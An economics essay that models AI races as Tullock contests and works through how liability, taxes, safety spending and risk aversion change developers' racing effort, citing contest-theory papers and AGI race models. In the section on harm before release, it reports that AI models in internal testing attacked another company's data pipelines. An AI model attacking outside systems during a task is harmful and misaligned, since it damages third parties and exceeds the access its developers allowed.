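# Liability as a charge on the winner in economic models of AI races

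## AI races as contests, and who pays for harm

An AI race is a competition in which several developers spend heavily to be first with a powerful AI system, and the first gains far more than the others. The winner is usually the developer that releases the system, and it may have to compensate people the system injures. This expected liability reduces the value of winning. Contest theory is a standard tool in economics for working out how competitors respond to a smaller prize. It grew out of work on rent-seeking, which is spending money to capture a privilege such as a monopoly.

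### Four developers and one prize

Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, defines a contest by its contenders, the efforts they make before anyone wins, a prize, a rule that turns efforts into chances of winning, and a cost for each effort. All of these have counterparts in AI. Take four developers, Aspen, Birch, Cedar and Elm, equally skilled and equally rich, each hoping to be first with a system that can do most office work. (The four are fictional, and so are the dollar figures that follow.)

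The prize, V, is how much more a developer has if it wins than if it loses. If a loser keeps a business worth $5 billion and the winner ends up with one worth $21 billion, the prize is $16 billion. Effort, x, is what a developer spends to raise its chance of winning, such as on chips, electricity and salaries. It never gets this money back.

The contest success function is the rule that turns everyone's efforts into each contestant's chance of winning. In the simplest Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, each entrant's chance is its share of total effort, as in a raffle where money buys tickets. If all four spend $3 billion, each has a 3/12, or 25%, chance of winning. If Elm alone doubles its spending, its chance rises to 6/15, or 40%. Tullock's general form raises efforts to a power before taking shares, and the power determines how much spending matters relative to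 luck. A developer that outspends a single rival four to one wins 80% of the time when the power is 1, two-thirds of the time when it is one-half, and half the time when it is 0.

To predict how much the four will spend, economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no contestant gains by changing its own choice alone. In the simple raffle's equilibrium, each spends $3 billion. Each then has a one-in-four chance of winning $16 billion, worth $4 billion on average, and clears an average of $1 billion after costs. If the other three still spent $3 billion each, Cedar would clear only about $0.91 billion on average by spending $2 billion, or about $0.92 billion by spending $4 billion. Corchón's formula for the spending x of each of n identical contestants competing for a prize V, x = (n − 1)V/n², also gives $3 billion.

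All four would do better if they agreed to spend only $1 billion each. Each would still win a quarter of the time, and its average profit would be $3 billion. But the agreement is not an equilibrium. If the other three kept to it, Aspen could spend $4 billion, win four times in seven, and raise its average profit to about $5.1 billion.

This model of a race leaves out time and has no finishing line. All developers choose how much to spend once, simultaneously, so none can react to a rival pulling ahead. The model still captures the pressure that each developer's spending puts on the others. It also doesn't require a single winner. Corchón points out that the chance of winning can be read as a share of the prize, so that 25% means a quarter of the market. The arithmetic is the same for developers that care only about average returns.

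Corchón's contestants choose only how hard to try. Models of AI races, including the older "Racing to the precipice" model, add a choice about safety. In a recent model, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, as summarised by UChicago Harris (2026), firms divide resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, and harmful outcomes become more likely. The firms may keep racing even when the expected value of reaching AGI has turned negative, because a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had stayed out. It therefore helps to define the prize as the gap between the value of winning and the value of losing, since a developer compares the two when deciding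 how hard to run, and a loss it would suffer either way doesn't affect the comparison.

### Liability as a deduction

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and damages are the sum due. Under a negligence rule, the victim has to show that the defendant was careless. California's general rule, which the California Legislature quotes in a bill analysis, bases liability on a person's "want of ordinary care or skill". Under strict liability, a careful defendant has to pay too, though for products the victim normally still has to prove a defect. A developer can't know in advance whether it will owe anything, but it can plan for its expected liability, which is the probability of harm, q, times the damages payable if harm occurs, D. Suppose the winner's system has a 10% chance of causing harm for which courts would award $40 billion. Expected liability is 0.1 × $40 billion, or $4 billion, which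 reduces the value of winning from $16 billion to $12 billion.

That subtraction assumes strict liability, or something close to it. If courts apply a negligence rule without error, a developer that takes the required care owes no damages, however much harm follows, so only the cost of that care is subtracted from its $16 billion. The subtraction also assumes that victims sue, win and collect all they are owed, which is impossible if the damages exceed the winner's assets.

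### Who is liable for an AI system

The European Union has the most developed rule. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product and anyone who develops a product as its manufacturer. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, the directive newly covers AI and makes manufacturers liable regardless of fault. The manufacturer of a defective product must pay for death and personal injury, for damage to property (unless the owner used it exclusively for professional purposes) and for the loss of non-professional data. Neither a contract nor national law may limit what the injured person can recover.

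Only individuals can claim, so a company whose servers an AI agent wrecks has to claim under other law. A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may restrict this defence, but where it applies it could matter a good deal for systems that their makers only partly understand.

The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. Germany's Bundestag passed its statute in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government still had not put a bill before parliament.

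The United States has no federal counterpart, only proposed bills. Senators Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would make developers liable for defective design and failure to warn. A deployer, meaning a person or business that uses the system, would count as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. In October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan that month would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Such bills move slowly; eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but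 none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. It creates no new duty to pay. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else shares the fault.

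### Why the bill usually goes to the leader

These rules apply to the winner of a race because it releases its system, although none of them mentions a race. Under the European Union's directive, a manufacturer owes nothing if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. So if Birch wins and the other three developers shelve their systems, only Birch can be liable. Economists can model this as winner-only liability, in which only the developer that won and deployed its system owes damages.

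In practice, developers that lose a race seldom shelve their systems, and several developers usually sell at once. The leader still tends to have the most users and the most capable system, and therefore the largest exposure to liability. If each developer's liability is proportional to its market share, the raffle arithmetic still holds. A developer with a quarter of the prize V bears a quarter of the expected damages qD, so it nets a quarter of V − qD.

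Harm before release is harder to fit into economic models that charge liability to the winner, because any entrant can cause it, whether or not it goes on to win. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that AI models in internal testing, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had attacked the data pipelines of Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident is the background to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). European product law covers such harm poorly. A company that develops software for its own use is a manufacturer, but it puts the software into service only when it first uses it in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. A test in California falls outside that definition, and it is debatable whether a test in Dublin would meet it.

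*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) observed that incidents with AI agents have intensified the dispute over who is responsible for harm during testing. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability act that covers testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). She faces centre-right opposition, and the European Commission withdrew its own AI liability proposal in 2025. Such a law would put a cost on taking part, which brings it closer to an all-entrant penalty, a charge that falls on every contestant, whoever wins.

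A trailing developer can also cause the harm. Suppose Elm, well behind, rushes out a weak system with few safeguards. If that system causes harm and Birch's, with ten times the users, causes none, Elm pays. When losers can also be liable, liability reduces the advantage of winning by the winner's expected bill minus the loser's. Say the winner expects to owe $4 billion and a loser $1 billion. Winning is then worth $17 billion instead of $21 billion, and losing $4 billion instead of $5 billion, so the gap narrows from $16 billion to $13 billion. If losers expected to owe more than the winner, the gap would widen, and liability would give everyone a stronger reason to win.

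Customers may also be liable. If a hospital retrains Birch's model and the altered version injures a patient, the hospital may be the one that pays, since the directive treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, as the manufacturer. A hospital that expects to pay damages will offer less for the model, so part of the expected liability still reduces Birch's prize through the lower price. The bill from Durbin and Hawley shifts liability to the developer more directly. Under the bill, a deployer that has to stand in for a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach may seek indemnification from that developer.

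### Three charges of equal size

Damages are one of several ways to take money from a winner. A fixed charge is a set sum that the winner pays whatever happens afterwards, such as a $4 billion licence fee due on release. A proportional charge is a share of the prize, such as a 25% tax on what the winner gains from the system, and the winner pays it only if the prize materialises. The winner pays a harm-contingent charge only if harm occurs, so safer conduct lowers the expected bill. Liability is a harm-contingent charge, as in the example above of $40 billion in damages with a 10% chance of falling due.

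Each of these costs the winner of the four-way race $4 billion on average, but their costs differ when circumstances change. In the table, the prize is assumed to keep its full value even if the harm occurs.

| Charge on the winner | Expected cost at the outset | If the prize turns out half as large | If the winner halves the risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: $4 billion fee | $4 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |
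| Proportional: 25% of the prize | $4 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Harm-contingent: $40 billion if harm occurs | $4 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion |

A winner facing the harm-contingent charge would spend up to $2 billion to halve the risk, but the other two charges give it no reason to spend anything on reducing the risk.

A charge on the winner of an AI race shrinks the prize, which should make developers less eager to win, but it won't necessarily make them more careful. A licence fee, for example, is the same for a safe system as for a dangerous one. Slowing the race isn't clearly good either. Corchón distinguishes contests that produce nothing of value, such as fights over monopoly rights, which a planner concerned with welfare would stop, from contests such as research and development, which the same planner might subsidise. An AI race has features of both. Few published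 models include both a race and a liability rule, so much of the work of finding out how a charge affects speed and safety consists of adding it to published payoffs and solving the models again.

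## How a smaller prize changes effort in a Tullock contest

In Tullock's general form, where r is the power on effort, each of n identical developers spends x = r(n − 1)V/n² in equilibrium. The raffle formula x = (n − 1)V/n² is the special case r = 1. The derivation shows why a charge on the winner reduces spending and by how much.

### From the prize to effort

A developer that spends x competing for a prize V earns an average profit of pV − x, where p is its chance of winning. That chance equals the developer's x^r divided by the sum of x^r for all developers. Differentiating p with respect to x gives rp(1 − p)/x, the rate at which extra effort raises the chance of winning. An extra dollar therefore adds little to the chance of a developer that is almost certain to win or almost certain to lose, and it adds less the more that developer has already spent.

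Each developer keeps spending until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V × rp(1 − p)/x = 1. Identical developers spend the same amount in equilibrium, so each has p = 1/n, and p(1 − p) equals (n − 1)/n². Solving for x gives x = r(n − 1)V/n². Corchón gives the same formula and proves that the contest has no other equilibrium when r is at most 1. The formula fails when r is high. With four developers and r above 4/3, it implies that each would lose money on average, but any of them could avoid the loss by spending nothing.

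Suppose Aspen, Birch, Cedar and Elm now compete for a prize of $100 billion, with r = 1. Each spends 3 × 100/16 = $18.75 billion, for a total of $75 billion. If one developer then spent another $1 billion, its chance of winning would rise by about one percentage point. One percent of $100 billion is $1 billion, so the extra spending would just break even.

### Taking expected liability off the prize

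Suppose the winner's system has a 40% chance of causing harm, for which the winner would owe $50 billion. The 40% is fixed for now, since letting developers choose how safe to be changes the problem. Expected liability is $20 billion, so the net prize is $80 billion. A percentage point of winning chance is now worth $0.8 billion, so the last billion each developer was spending costs more than its expected return. In the new equilibrium, each developer spends 3 × 80/16 = $15 billion, and the total is $60 billion.

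The prize and effort have both shrunk by a fifth. They always shrink in the same proportion in this model, whatever the number of developers or the power, because V enters the formula only as a multiplier. Corchón's survey doesn't cover liability, but if only the winner pays it, average profit is p(V − qD) − x, which is the original expression with a smaller prize.

If only one developer reacted to the smaller prize, it would cut its spending much further. If the other three kept spending $18.75 billion each, Aspen's best reply to a net prize of $80 billion would be about $10.8 billion. When the others cut back as well, the same spending gives Aspen a better chance of winning, and its best reply rises to $15 billion.

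This also means the developers together lose less than the winner expects to pay in liability. The winner expects to pay $20 billion, but each developer's average profit falls from $6.25 billion to $5 billion, a combined loss of $5 billion for all four. They save the other $15 billion by racing less hard.

The same expected liability reduces effort by a smaller percentage when the prize is much larger. With V at $1,000 billion, effort per developer falls by 2%, from $187.5 billion to $183.75 billion. Total effort falls by $15 billion, as before, but from $750 billion. To cut effort by a fifth, expected liability would have to be $200 billion, which at a 40% risk means damages of $500 billion. If damages grew in proportion to the prize, for instance because a more valuable system had more users to injure, liability would still reduce effort by the same percentage. If they didn't, the percentage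 reduction would be smallest in the races with the largest prizes.

The exact proportion depends on some simplifications, including a constant price for effort. If a developer had to pay four times as much for twice the computing power, a 20% smaller prize would still reduce its spending by 20%, but the computing power it bought would fall by only about 11%. The direction of the effect holds more generally. Corchón proves that effort rises with the prize whenever extra effort has a constant or diminishing influence on the outcome and a constant or rising cost.

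The example also assumes that all four developers stay in the race. Corchón also considers contestants who can do something productive instead, and finds that a larger prize attracts more of them. Suppose each developer could make $6 billion in another line of business. Without liability, each of the four expects a profit of $6.25 billion and stays. With liability, each would expect only $5 billion, so one leaves. The remaining three spend about $17.8 billion each, up from $15 billion with four developers, because each now has a better chance of winning. Total effort still drops to about $53 billion, which is 29% less than without liability, compared with 20% less if all four had stayed.

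### A tax that leaves effort unchanged

Glazer and Konrad (1999), in *Taxation of rent-seeking activities*, found conditions under which taxes on firms' realised profits and on their spending in the contest don't reduce effort. They covered contests in which a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, as in the raffle, and contests in which the highest bidder always wins.

If the government takes 20% of each developer's profit after deducting effort and refunds 20% of each loser's loss, average profit after tax is 0.8(pV − x). The tax makes winning less valuable, but a billion dollars of effort now costs the developer only $0.8 billion. These two changes cancel out, so the best level of effort stays the same and each developer still spends $18.75 billion. Corchón uses the same principle when he rescales contestants' payoffs without altering the equilibrium.

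Without the refund to losers, a tax on the winner's profit would reduce effort, though by less than liability does. With the refund, the winner pays $16.25 billion in tax on a profit of $81.25 billion, and each loser gets back $3.75 billion of the $18.75 billion it spent. An established company might get that refund by setting the loss against profits from its other products, but a start-up with no other profits couldn't, at least not right away.

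| Charge, with a prize of $100 billion | Effort per developer | Total effort | Average profit per developer | Average amount collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $18.75 billion | $75 billion | $6.25 billion | $0 |
| Expected liability of $20 billion | $15 billion | $60 billion | $5 billion | $20 billion |
| 20% profit tax, losers refunded | $18.75 billion | $75 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
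| 20% profit tax on the winner, no refunds | $16.4 billion | $65.8 billion | $4.4 billion | $16.7 billion |

These figures are calculations from the raffle model, not results from Glazer and Konrad. In the second and third rows, developers earn the same average profit under liability as under the refunded tax, but they spend $15 billion less on the race under liability. The effect of a charge on the industry's profits is therefore a poor guide to how much it slows the industry down.

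Damages work like the deduction from the prize. Compensation depends on what the victims lost, so a winner that spent $30 billion on chips owes the same as one that spent $15 billion, and a loser gets no refund. If developers can deduct both damages and race spending, adding an ordinary profit tax leaves effort at $15 billion, because the tax reduces the prize, damages and spending by the same proportion. An award that took the winner's profits would be closer to the tax in the table's last row, provided the court let the winner subtract its development costs first.

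### When the size of the bill is uncertain

So far, an expected liability of $20 billion has had the same effect as a certain fee of $20 billion, but the winner in the example pays either $50 billion or nothing. A risk-averse developer, one that prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average, would care about the difference. A founder with most of their wealth in one firm is probably risk-averse, while a large listed company whose shareholders own many other stocks may not be.

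Risk aversion can lower or raise effort in a contest. Spending on effort makes losing worse, because the money is gone either way, but it also makes losing less likely. Skaperdas and Gan (1995), in *Risk Aversion in Contests*, found that under limited liability, which caps how much a contestant can lose, the more risk-averse contestant always has the better chance of winning. Without that cap, that contestant may or may not have the better chance.

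Treich (2010), in *Risk-aversion and prudence in rent-seeking games*, found that when contestants all have the same attitude to risk, they spend less if they are risk-averse and "prudent" than if they care only about average payoffs. Being prudent roughly means that a given risk bothers them more when they are poorer. Such contestants spend even less if the prize becomes risky while its average stays the same. Menegatti (2020), in *Risk aversion in two-period rent-seeking games*, showed that in a contest spread over two periods, more risk aversion reduces effort even without prudence.

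All of these contestants pay for their own effort. Start-ups often race with investors' money, which makes them more like the young golfers described by Liu, Rettenmaier and colleagues (2017) in *Risk and Risk Aversion Effects in Contests with Contingent Payments*. A sponsor covers a golfer's expenses in return for a share of any winnings, so the golfer pays only after winning. Under that arrangement, risk aversion increases effort, because trying harder no longer makes losing worse. A smaller prize still reduces effort and, if the contestants are prudent, so does a riskier prize with the same average. Liability makes the prize smaller and riskier, so it should reduce effort whether the contestants or their investors pay for it.

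The extra effect of the risk may be modest. Suppose each of the four developers would accept a certain $38 billion in place of an even chance of $100 billion or nothing, and that its dislike of risk doesn't change with its wealth. Solving the equilibrium condition that Liu and colleagues give for contestants who pay their own costs, with the raffle's odds, produces effort of about $14.1 billion each without any charge. A certain $20 billion fee lowers it to $12.0 billion, and a 40% chance of owing $50 billion lowers it to $11.6 billion. Most of the reduction comes from the average cost of liability. (The numbers are a new calculation; the paper has no example of this kind.)

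Developers may also divide a market instead of competing for a single prize. Skaperdas and Gan found that risk aversion does not affect the outcome if the shares are certain. But the market's value can be uncertain, and liability is one reason. *Risky Rents* (Guigou, Lovat and Treich, 2016) models identical risk-averse contestants who compete for shares of a prize of uncertain value. They always spend less than they would if the prize were fixed at its average value.

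Making an already risky prize riskier has a less predictable effect. If a 40% chance of owing $50 billion becomes a 25% chance of owing $80 billion, expected liability is still $20 billion, but the worst case is worse. Guigou and colleagues show that in such a case risk aversion reduces effort, while prudence increases it because a larger share of the market becomes more valuable to someone worried about a bad outcome. The net effect depends on the contestants' preferences. Rarer, larger awards therefore won't necessarily slow a race more than frequent, smaller ones with the same expected cost.

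### What people do in laboratory contests

Contest experiments usually give people some money, let them spend it on chances to win a prize, and compare their spending with the equilibrium. People spend far more than the equilibrium amount. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed experiments in which the median overspending was 72%. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, revisit earlier analyses of 30 Tullock experiments, which found that overspending increases with the number of contestants.

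If the four developers overspent by 72%, each would put in $32.25 billion. Together they would spend $129 billion on a prize worth $100 billion.

The effect of liability on such a race depends on why people overspend. Sheremeta lists several explanations, including bounded rationality (people make mistakes or use rules of thumb) and a utility of winning (people enjoy winning for its own sake). If developers spend 72% too much whatever the prize, liability still cuts effort by 20%, to $25.8 billion each. If they instead overspend because beating the others is worth an extra $72 billion to them, the prize is effectively $172 billion. Liability takes $20 billion off that but doesn't reduce the enjoyment of winning, so effort falls by only about 12%, to $28.5 billion each.

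Differences in risk preferences don't seem to fully explain how people play. Schmidt, Shupp and Walker ran three contests that should look identical to anyone who cares only about the average payoff. No mix of risk preferences could reconcile people's choices with equilibrium play. They could produce similar patterns by combining differences in risk preferences with a model in which people make errors, but less often the more they would lose.

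The experiment closest to a race with liability is by Onculer and Croson (2005), in *Rent-Seeking for a Risky Rent*. They recruited 174 students in the United States and 127 in Turkey, and left out 17 who did badly on a quiz about the rules. In the basic version, each student had 30 cards and sent some to the experimenter, who shuffled a group's cards together and drew one to pick the winner. To decide whether the winner got any money, the experimenter mixed the winner's unspent cards with enough blanks to make 30 and drew again. If the card wasn't a blank, the winner got $20 (or 2 million Turkish lira). A winner who had spent 10 cards thus had a two-in-three chance of being paid, and one who had spent 20 had a one-in-three chance.

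In groups of two, students spent 15.41 cards on average, compared with an equilibrium of 10. In groups of four, they spent 17.39, compared with a predicted 13. Some students started with 60 cards instead of 30, and in groups of four their average spending was close to the prediction. Overspending reduced expected earnings by 13% to 48%, depending on the version. Students weren't just responding to overspending by others, since they spent about five cards more than the best reply to what their own group did. In theory, risk aversion can't explain this, because every student ended up with either the full prize or nothing, so the only sensible aim was to maximise the chance of winning it.

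Onculer and Croson suspect that the students were short-sighted and concentrated on winning the first draw. One student wrote of spending more early on to "clear out my competition for later". If AI developers think the same way, they will give too little weight to damages they would owe only after winning. If all four developers ignored half of their expected liability, they would behave as if the net prize were $90 billion. Each would spend about $16.9 billion, and liability would cut effort by 10% instead of 20%.

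The parallel with liability is loose, though. The students' own spending determined the risk in the second draw, whereas the 40% risk of harm in the four-developer example is fixed. The experiment also can't show whether people race less for a smaller prize, because the prize was the same for everyone and equilibrium spending in the card game doesn't depend on its size. As predicted, students with 60 cards spent about six more than students with 30 when each faced a single rival with 30, and average spending was higher in groups of four than in groups of two.

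## How liability changes safety spending in a Tullock contest

Holding the risk of harm at 40% simplified the calculation of effort, but developers can reduce that risk by testing a system for longer, training it to refuse dangerous requests, or monitoring how customers use it. Liability gives them a reason to do so. If a developer spends s on safety and q(s) is the remaining probability of harm, its average profit is p(V − q(s)D) − x − s.

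Suppose a developer that spends s billion dollars on safety has a probability q(s) = 0.4e^(−s) of causing harm if it wins. The risk is 40% with no safety spending, and every $0.69 billion spent halves it. The prize is still $100 billion, damages are still $50 billion, and Aspen, Birch, Cedar and Elm still compete in the simple raffle. The results for these four developers are new calculations from the raffle payoffs, not published findings. Without liability, safety spending earns a developer nothing in this model, so all four spend nothing on it and the risk stays at 40%. Each puts $18.75 billion into the race.

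### Spending on safety before anyone wins

Developers have to pay for some kinds of safety, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, while they are still building. An extra dollar spent this way lowers the winner's expected damages by −q′(s)D. A developer owes damages only if it wins, which happens with probability p, so the dollar saves it p × (−q′(s)D) on average. It keeps spending until that saving equals one dollar. With n identical developers, p = 1/n, so each spends until −q′(s)D = n.

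In the example this becomes 20e^(−s) = 4, so each developer spends about $1.6 billion on safety and the risk falls to 8%. Expected liability falls from $20 billion to $4 billion, which leaves a net prize of $96 billion. The effort formula then gives $18 billion of effort per developer.

With eight developers, the condition would be 20e^(−s) = 8, and the risk would be 16%. Each developer spends less on safety when it has more rivals, because it discounts the harm by its chance of losing. All n developers pay for safety but only one releases a system, so society pays n times for each improvement it uses. Expected harm plus total safety spending is q(s)D + ns, which is smallest when −q′(s)D = n. Developers acting separately therefore choose the level of safety spending that minimises this sum, as long as damages equal the actual harm. In the four-way race, the sum is $10.4 billion. If each of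 the four developers spent $3 billion, the risk would fall to 2%, but the sum would rise to $13 billion.

The argument fails if every developer can use the safety research that others pay for. Each would still count only a quarter of the benefit, so together they would spend $1.6 billion and stop at a risk of 8%. With no duplicated research, the best total would now be $3 billion, with a risk of 2%, so the developers would be spending too little.

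Even without sharing, the developers would earn more if they all spent less on safety. Each earns about $4.4 billion on average, compared with $5 billion when the risk was fixed at 40%. Safer systems make winning more valuable, and the developers use up most of that gain by racing harder. If they could agree on safety spending but not on effort, they would earn the most by spending $0.22 billion each on safety, which would leave the risk at 32%.

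Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found something similar in a market without a race. A provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots, and the firms bear the cost of accidents like bad legal advice. These firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Fewer accidents lower a firm's costs and let it take sales from its rivals, but the industry doesn't gain from sales that move from one firm to another. The provider may spend too little, because it doesn't capture the full value of making the model safer.

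### Spending on safety after winning

A developer can leave other safety work, such as final testing or monitoring after release, until it has won. By then it knows it will owe any damages, so it spends until an extra dollar reduces expected damages by one dollar, which is where −q′(s)D = 1. The number of rivals no longer affects this spending. In the example, the condition is 20e^(−s) = 1, so the winner spends about $3 billion, which lowers the risk to 2% and expected liability to $1 billion.

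Safety and liability together cost the winner about $4 billion, so the net prize is again about $96 billion and effort is again about $18 billion. The two cases match this closely only by coincidence. But the losers buy no safety, so each developer's average profit is $6 billion instead of $4.4 billion.

The table also shows what happens when safety is ten times as expensive, so that halving the risk costs $6.9 billion.

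| | Safety spending | Risk of harm | Effort per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | None | 40% | $18.75 billion |
| Liability, risk can't be reduced | None | 40% | $15 billion |
| Liability, safety bought before winning | $1.6 billion by each developer | 8% | $18 billion |
| Liability, safety bought after winning | $3 billion by the winner | 2% | $18 billion |
| Liability, expensive safety before winning | None | 40% | $15 billion |
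| Liability, expensive safety after winning | $6.9 billion by the winner | 20% | $15.6 billion |

When safety is cheap, liability makes systems safer and barely slows the race. A winner that can still spend on safety will choose the amount that minimizes its safety spending plus expected damages, and liability reduces the prize by only that total. The total can't exceed the $20 billion in damages the winner would expect to pay if it spent nothing on safety, and it may be far lower.

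If developers could buy safety, a regulator that raised damages would get much safer systems but would do little to slow the race. Suppose damages rose to $300 billion. If the risk were stuck at 40%, expected liability would be $120 billion, more than the prize, and nobody would race. If safety were cheap and could be bought after winning, the winner would spend about $4.8 billion on it to bring its expected liability down to $1 billion, and effort would be $17.7 billion. If developers had to buy safety before winning, effort would stay at $18 billion and the risk would fall to 1.3%.

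### When safer systems encourage faster racing

When safety is cheap, effort rises from $15 billion to $18 billion under the same liability rule. This rebound does no harm in the example, because the risk depends on safety spending and not on speed. Speed does affect the risk in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), where three AI companies choose how much of their computing power to use for research, and a catastrophe at any of them wipes out what all three have at stake. With 5% of computing power going to safety, each company puts 50% into research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If a rule raises the safety share to 25%, the companies raise their research share to 75%, and the probability falls only to about 54%.

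Gan also made safety research in the model a quarter more productive. If the companies kept the same speed, this would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63%, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario in which the companies bear the shared catastrophe rather than pay damages. The mechanism would still apply to liability wherever going faster makes a system more dangerous, and the fall in risk from 40% to 8% would then be too optimistic.

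A charge that only shrinks the prize could make systems less safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a contest in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. In its numerical solution for two identical developers, a higher price for computing power improves safety only if better performance makes safety much harder to achieve. If performance and safety both grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, a 1% gain in performance must reduce the odds of avoiding disaster by more than 1% for the higher price to improve safety. Otherwise, developers cut back on both, and the system becomes less safe.

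Doubling the price of computing power in that model has the same effect as halving both the prize and the cost of a disaster, because only their size relative to the price matters. So if a disaster costs developers nothing beyond the lost prize, the finding also applies to a proportional charge. Such a charge weakens a developer's reason to prevent a disaster by reducing what it would lose in one, whereas liability increases that loss.

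### When the customers are the victims

The example assumes that harm falls on outsiders, whose losses don't affect the price of the system. Baumann and Heine (2013), in *Innovation, Tort Law, and Competition*, studied a patent race in which the winner sells to the people its product may injure. Buyers can't see how careful a firm has been, but they know the usual risk and pay less if they won't receive full compensation. In equilibrium, the winner bears the whole expected harm under any liability rule, through damages or a lower price, so making it liable doesn't reduce the prize any further. But liability gives the winner a reason to take care, which the lower price doesn't, because buyers wouldn't notice the improvement.

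For the four developers, this reverses the effect on effort. Without liability, buyers expect a 40% risk and pay $20 billion less, so each developer puts $15 billion into the race. With full liability and cheap safety, the systems become much safer, but the net prize is about $96 billion and each developer puts in $18 billion, which speeds up the race.

In Baumann and Heine's patent race, higher damages slow firms down because the only way to make the product safer is to launch it later. With more firms in the race, the launch comes earlier and the risk is higher. They argue that courts may need to award punitive damages, meaning damages greater than the harm done, to offset the pressure of competition.

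### A fixed budget for speed and safety

So far, each developer could pay for safety without giving up speed by spending more in total. That may be unrealistic if the supply of chips or skilled researchers is limited. Suppose each developer has $10 billion, can't raise more, and has no other use for the money. Every dollar spent on safety now reduces spending on speed. Unlike in Gan's model, speed itself doesn't make the system riskier.

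Without liability, each developer spends all $10 billion on speed and the risk is 40%. With liability, moving one dollar to safety at that point would cut a developer's expected damages by $5, given its one-in-four chance of winning. The same dollar is worth only $1.50 if spent on speed. As the developer moves more money to safety, the value of another dollar of safety falls and the value of another dollar of speed rises. The two are equal when (1 − 1/n)(V − q(s)D)/x = −q′(s)D, where s is spending on safety and x = 10 − s is spending on speed, both in billions of dollars. The solution is about $9 billion for speed and $1 billion for safety, with a risk of about 15%.

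Speed falls by about 10% here, compared with 4% when developers could spend freely, and the risk ends up higher than the 8% they reached by buying safety before winning. A budget limit makes speed scarce, so developers are more reluctant to give it up. With $20 billion each, they would spend about $1.6 billion on safety and reduce the risk to 8%.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that people would make this calculation. Pairs of participants raced for at least five rounds. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback, but only a player who won or tied could suffer one, so the setback worked rather like winner-only liability.

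Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option. An analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance suggested that people responded more to the race than to this risk. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and falling behind tended to have the same effect. The experiment varied the probability of a penalty but not its size, and the participants weren't companies with lawyers and insurers. But if developers behave the same way, the model overstates how much a given increase in damages would improve safety.

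### The AGI race model

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) puts firms in much the same position. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first. Safety lowers the risk of "doom", an existential catastrophe, but delays AGI. When there are more firms, a larger part of the industry's fixed pool of resources goes into speed, which raises the risk that AGI brings doom once a firm reaches it.

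The fixed-budget example gives a similar result. If eight developers with $5 billion each replace the four with $10 billion each, the industry's total stays at $40 billion, but the risk under liability rises from 15% to 31%. If four new developers with $10 billion each join the original four instead, the risk rises only to 17%. Most of the increase to 31% therefore comes from splitting the budget into smaller pieces. Gan still found that competition has a large effect in a model where companies keep their own computing power when others enter. Research took 11% of computing power with two companies and 50% with three.

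Adding competitors doesn't always make a race more dangerous. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are at least two players, but they become less reckless as more join.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also identify a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below that size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources are more likely to improve safety when there are few firms, because the firms can then spend more on safety as well as on speed. Limiting computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry.

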